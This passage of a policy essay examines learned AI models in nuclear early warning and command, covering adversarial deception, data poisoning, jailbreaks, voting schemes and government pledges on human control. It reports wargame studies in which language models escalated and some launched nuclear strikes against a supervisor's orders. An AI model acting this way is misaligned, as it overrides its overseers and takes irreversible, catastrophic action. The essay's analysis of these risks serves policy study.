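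Lohn may not have reversed his position, because the 2018 paper mostly relays other people's opinions. When Geist and Lohn write that vulnerability is intrinsic to most learning techniques, they are reporting the view of one discussion group in San Francisco, which is weak evidence of what Lohn himself believed. In 2020 he wrote *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers on the cybersecurity of machine learning, so he evidently thought the danger deserved officials' attention. In 2022 his team ran its own experiments and found one part of a common worry exaggerated, but that doesn't show he had ever shared the worry.

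The two papers also cover different dangers. Geist and Lohn looked as far ahead as 2040 and considered an AI that advises leaders on escalation. An opponent might hack it, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested only input manipulation, and only as a way to hide an object from sensors, so their results don't address most of the 2018 concerns.

The papers do overlap on the search for an enemy's mobile missile launchers, and there they conflict. The San Francisco group thought a state could protect its launchers by deceiving the models used to find them, which it found reassuring because hidden launchers can survive a first strike. Lohn's later team found that hiding a vehicle this way is difficult. If the Pentagon's models are harder to fool than academics thought, an opponent's launchers are easier to find, and the opponent has more reason to fire early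 in a crisis.

The 2022 team also found that older ways of hiding things often work better, which makes the conflict smaller. Participants in RAND's third workshop had already guessed something similar. When the organisers asked how they would stop an opponent from using AI to hunt their launchers, they suggested attacking the opponent's sensors and communications rather than the AI.

Geist seems to have moved in the opposite direction. According to *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, expects AI to create a "deception-dominant" world, where putting false data into an opponent's systems is easier than detecting it. But Lohn's team left decoys and other false targets for later work, so the two former co-authors do not contradict each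 other. If both are right, an opponent would find it easier to make a sensor model report things that aren't there than to hide things from it, and false alarms would be the more pressing danger for nuclear warning.

### What governments promised

Official policy changed more visibly, but on the decision to launch rather than warning. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged Washington to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, made a similar suggestion at the White House that year. He told ChinaTalk that defence officials thought it was weird and wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. In his account, the promise slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear policy,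 almost because officials had more important matters to argue about.

In the review, the United States promises human involvement in every step that is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. An attack assessment is among the most important information for such a decision, so the promise would naturally cover nuclear warning. But it only requires a human to take part in each critical step. The United States could keep it even if a learned model filtered the satellite data, combined them with radar reports and drafted the summary for the president.

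Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment in the same year. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, after about two years of American effort, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then at the National Security Council, calls this statement much simpler and less expansive than the American one. He would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting.

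Russia has made no such commitment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), although there are signs that its officials think similarly.

Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act named three areas of concern: how weapons systems function, how forces check that an order is genuine, and the requirement that people carry out the president's decision. None of these covers the information the president receives before deciding.

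Vaddi says Congress also encouraged machine learning for decision support, including combining sensor data, while telling the Pentagon not to add risk to its strategic forces. He thinks the requirement for human action may go further than the earlier promises, because it could apply to both the president and commanders in the field. American policy therefore now sets stricter rules for how people carry out a nuclear order, but it also gives more support to AI that gathers the information behind that order.

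In 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, a Pentagon spokesman repeated that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and said the department was not considering any change. Five years earlier, department officials had found it odd to say so at all. This change in attitude doesn't affect the case for or against using learned models in nuclear warning, a use McGuire supported throughout.

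None of these promises sets a standard for how well a warning model must resist deception. People at the Federation's workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where to allow AI in NC3.

### Judging AI by its function

The Federation of American Scientists held a second meeting in February 2026, again with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. More than 60 people came, twice as many as the year before. According to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the participants thought it unhelpful to divide opinion into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI". They wanted analysts to specify the system, the nuclear function it would serve and what people would still do before judging the risk.

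Jon Wolfsthal, who directed the Federation's work on global risks, had explained the appeal of this approach in a paper for the 2025 workshop. He wrote that experts' opinions on AI in nuclear command tend to follow their beliefs about nuclear weapons, and he compared those beliefs to theology. The experts argue more constructively about particular uses. For example, someone who distrusts automation in general may have no objection to software that predicts when a missile part will fail.

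The main change since 2022 is probably that more people, including those who organise meetings for policymakers, now start from which functions AI should serve rather than whether to admit it at all. But analysts were already sorting uses by function before then. RAND's workshops discussed finding launchers separately from advising leaders. In 2019, Horowitz and his co-authors distinguished between detecting unusual activity and estimating the chance of a first strike. Even Avin and Amadae's ban, also from 2019, came in a table that treated different systems differently. Firm opposition has also survived, as Saltini's call for a moratorium shows.

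The Federation's 2025 and 2026 reports differ on the risk of using AI in early warning, but they do not show that anyone changed their mind about learned models. The 2025 report lists early warning among the low-stakes uses, referring to "classic" AI, which follows written rules. In 2026, a different group of participants discussed AI more broadly. They thought that using AI to combine early-warning data might increase the risk of accidental error, and the Federation recommended testing nuclear-related AI for false alarms and adversarial manipulation.

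In 2025, the Federation asked officials to compare any proposed AI system with other ways of getting the same benefit, such as a change of doctrine. This improves on a simple list of permitted functions. For example, supporters often promise that AI will give the president more time. Giving up the option of launch under attack would provide far more time than a faster model could, without giving an opponent a new model to deceive.

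In 2026, the Federation proposed "firebreaks", which would require new reviews, tests and authorisation before anyone moved a tool from a support task to a riskier one. This would stop an agency from quietly moving a maintenance program into a warning role. It would work less well where a tool's role changes without a decision, as when a classifier that only ranks events becomes a filter because an officer has too many events to check.

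In a paper for the 2026 meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, places individual uses of AI on a scale from low risk and high benefit to high risk. He takes a favourable view of its use in early warning, where he thinks it could speed up the assessment of a possible attack by comparing sensor data with earlier launches and adding intelligence about an opponent's readiness and patrols. He admits some risk of a false alarm but calls it "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's partly automated system.

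Long may be right about accidents, but he does not discuss an opponent who tries to deceive the model. The extra information he would give it could make deception easier, because a state controls how ready its own forces look. It could keep its bombers on the ground and its submarines on their usual patrols until it fired. This could deceive human analysts too, but a fusion model that treated low readiness as evidence against an attack might discount a correct satellite report within seconds, before an analyst could question it.

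### From pictures to language models

Before 2022, many standard examples of adversarial attacks involved pictures. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe a 3D-printed turtle that a computer vision program mistook for a rifle. Since then, the nuclear debate has turned towards language models and other software that might advise a leader. The Federation's 2025 workshop focused on decision support, and participants thought AI was riskier in intelligence and surveillance once they imagined generative models doing the work.

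Wolfsthal gives an example of how such software could influence people. A green box labeled "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one labeled "missile launch preparation detected" could describe the same event but would convey very different levels of urgency.

Much of the worry about language models comes from simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two sets of experiments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues asked five models to play the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate early, sometimes suddenly. Most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger.

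Vaddi warns that the results of a wargame depend on what its designers want to test, and McGuire expects that newer models may behave differently. But the models in these experiments escalated without anyone deceiving them, so people who want AI kept out of nuclear decisions have gained an argument that does not depend on adversarial vulnerability. That argument has little force against a model that recognises rocket plumes, since such a model does not choose a policy.

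Decision support was already part of the dispute in 2018, when Geist and Lohn used an AI adviser as one of their main examples. Some people at their workshops wanted to keep nuclear decisions strictly under human control, while others thought this was unrealistic. Software that can act as such an adviser now exists, but public sources do not show whether any generative model is part of NC3.

Adversarial attack is also still part of the discussion. People at the 2025 workshop noted that hackers can almost instantly "jailbreak" a language model, or get it to ignore its restrictions. The workshop's background paper also warned about poisoned data and inputs with changes too small for people to notice.

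Sensor models now receive less attention. NC3 contains more than 200 programmes, so the 2025 workshop focused on the uses that seemed most dangerous, which did not include early warning. That choice was reasonable, but it does not show that a learned model in a warning satellite has become harder to deceive.

### The president's information as a target

For a study, NTI's researchers interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. The researchers started from the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough, because an opponent could corrupt the information that the human relies on. Several of the specialists feared that a president might make "good decisions based on bad information".

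An opponent might want the president to believe in an attack that is not happening, to doubt a real one, or to doubt that American forces could retaliate. The specialists suggested many ways to try this, including faked recordings of trusted advisers, poisoned data, and cyber or physical attacks on sensors. An opponent could also use data from phones and apps to identify the people who operate nuclear forces, then deceive, harass or blackmail them. One specialist imagined operations prepared over years that could reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more.

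Some computer security researchers have also shifted their focus from attacks on the model to attacks on the rest of the system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites RAND's 2022 report for the claim that academic attacks may fail in real conditions. The paper argues that attackers who already have access to the network often find it more practical to break into the AI part of a system than to calculate a deceptive input. In a warning system with well-protected links, getting that access could be the hardest part of the attack.

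This wider view weakens both sides of the original dispute. If an opponent can mislead the president by another route, a very robust warning model is worth less, and so is keeping learned models out of warning systems.

There are good reasons to doubt that it marks a change of mind, though. Shaw and colleagues deliberately asked how an opponent could combine new technologies against nuclear forces, and they contrast this question with the usual debate about AI. The question was broad, so the answers were too, and they do not present those answers as a consensus. Also, in 2018 Geist and Lohn had already considered an opponent who misleads an AI adviser.

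Shaw and colleagues also list better warning first among the opportunities. Many of the specialists thought more sensors and better data fusion could reduce false warnings and give leaders more confidence in real ones. Since no large nuclear attack has happened, engineers would have to train such a system partly on artificial data. One specialist urged great care in creating and checking that data.

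To protect against a model's mistakes, Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would vote. This would work well if the models' errors were independent. With three such models, each wrong in 1 percent of cases, at least two would be wrong together in only about 1 case in 3,400.

The calculation changes when an opponent is trying to fool the models, because an input that fools one model often fools another, as it did in RAND's black-box test. If an input fools one of the three models and has an 80 percent chance of fooling each of the other two, there is a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that at least one of them also fails, which is enough to lose the vote. Voting would protect against deliberate deception only if the models differed enough that the same input would not fool most of them.

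### A back seat at the Pentagon

Paul Scharre co-wrote the 2019 study with Horowitz. In 2024, he and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They reassessed that argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), writing that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

The Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. Scharre and Depp had called for China's 2024 statement and welcome it as a valuable first step, but they describe overall progress as modest.

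This is a judgment about the Pentagon's priorities and does not suggest that Scharre has become more or less confident in learned models for warning. In 2019, he and his co-authors thought such models too immature for unsupervised nuclear work. In 2025, after AI had improved enormously, he was still pointing to the lack of real strikes to train them on.

The Federation of American Scientists recorded practical reasons for slow adoption at its 2025 workshop. Much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI, and former officials said the people who work on it are unwilling to take risks. Participants saw the delay as a chance to decide where AI belongs before modernisation makes it easier to install. They may have less time than they hoped, because the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026 to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces.

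Learned models could also reach nuclear command through conventional systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to help commanders combine information from every part of the armed forces. AI is central to the strategy's plans for making sense of incoming data, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. A model adopted to analyse conventional battles could therefore influence a nuclear assessment, even if nobody had tested it for that purpose.
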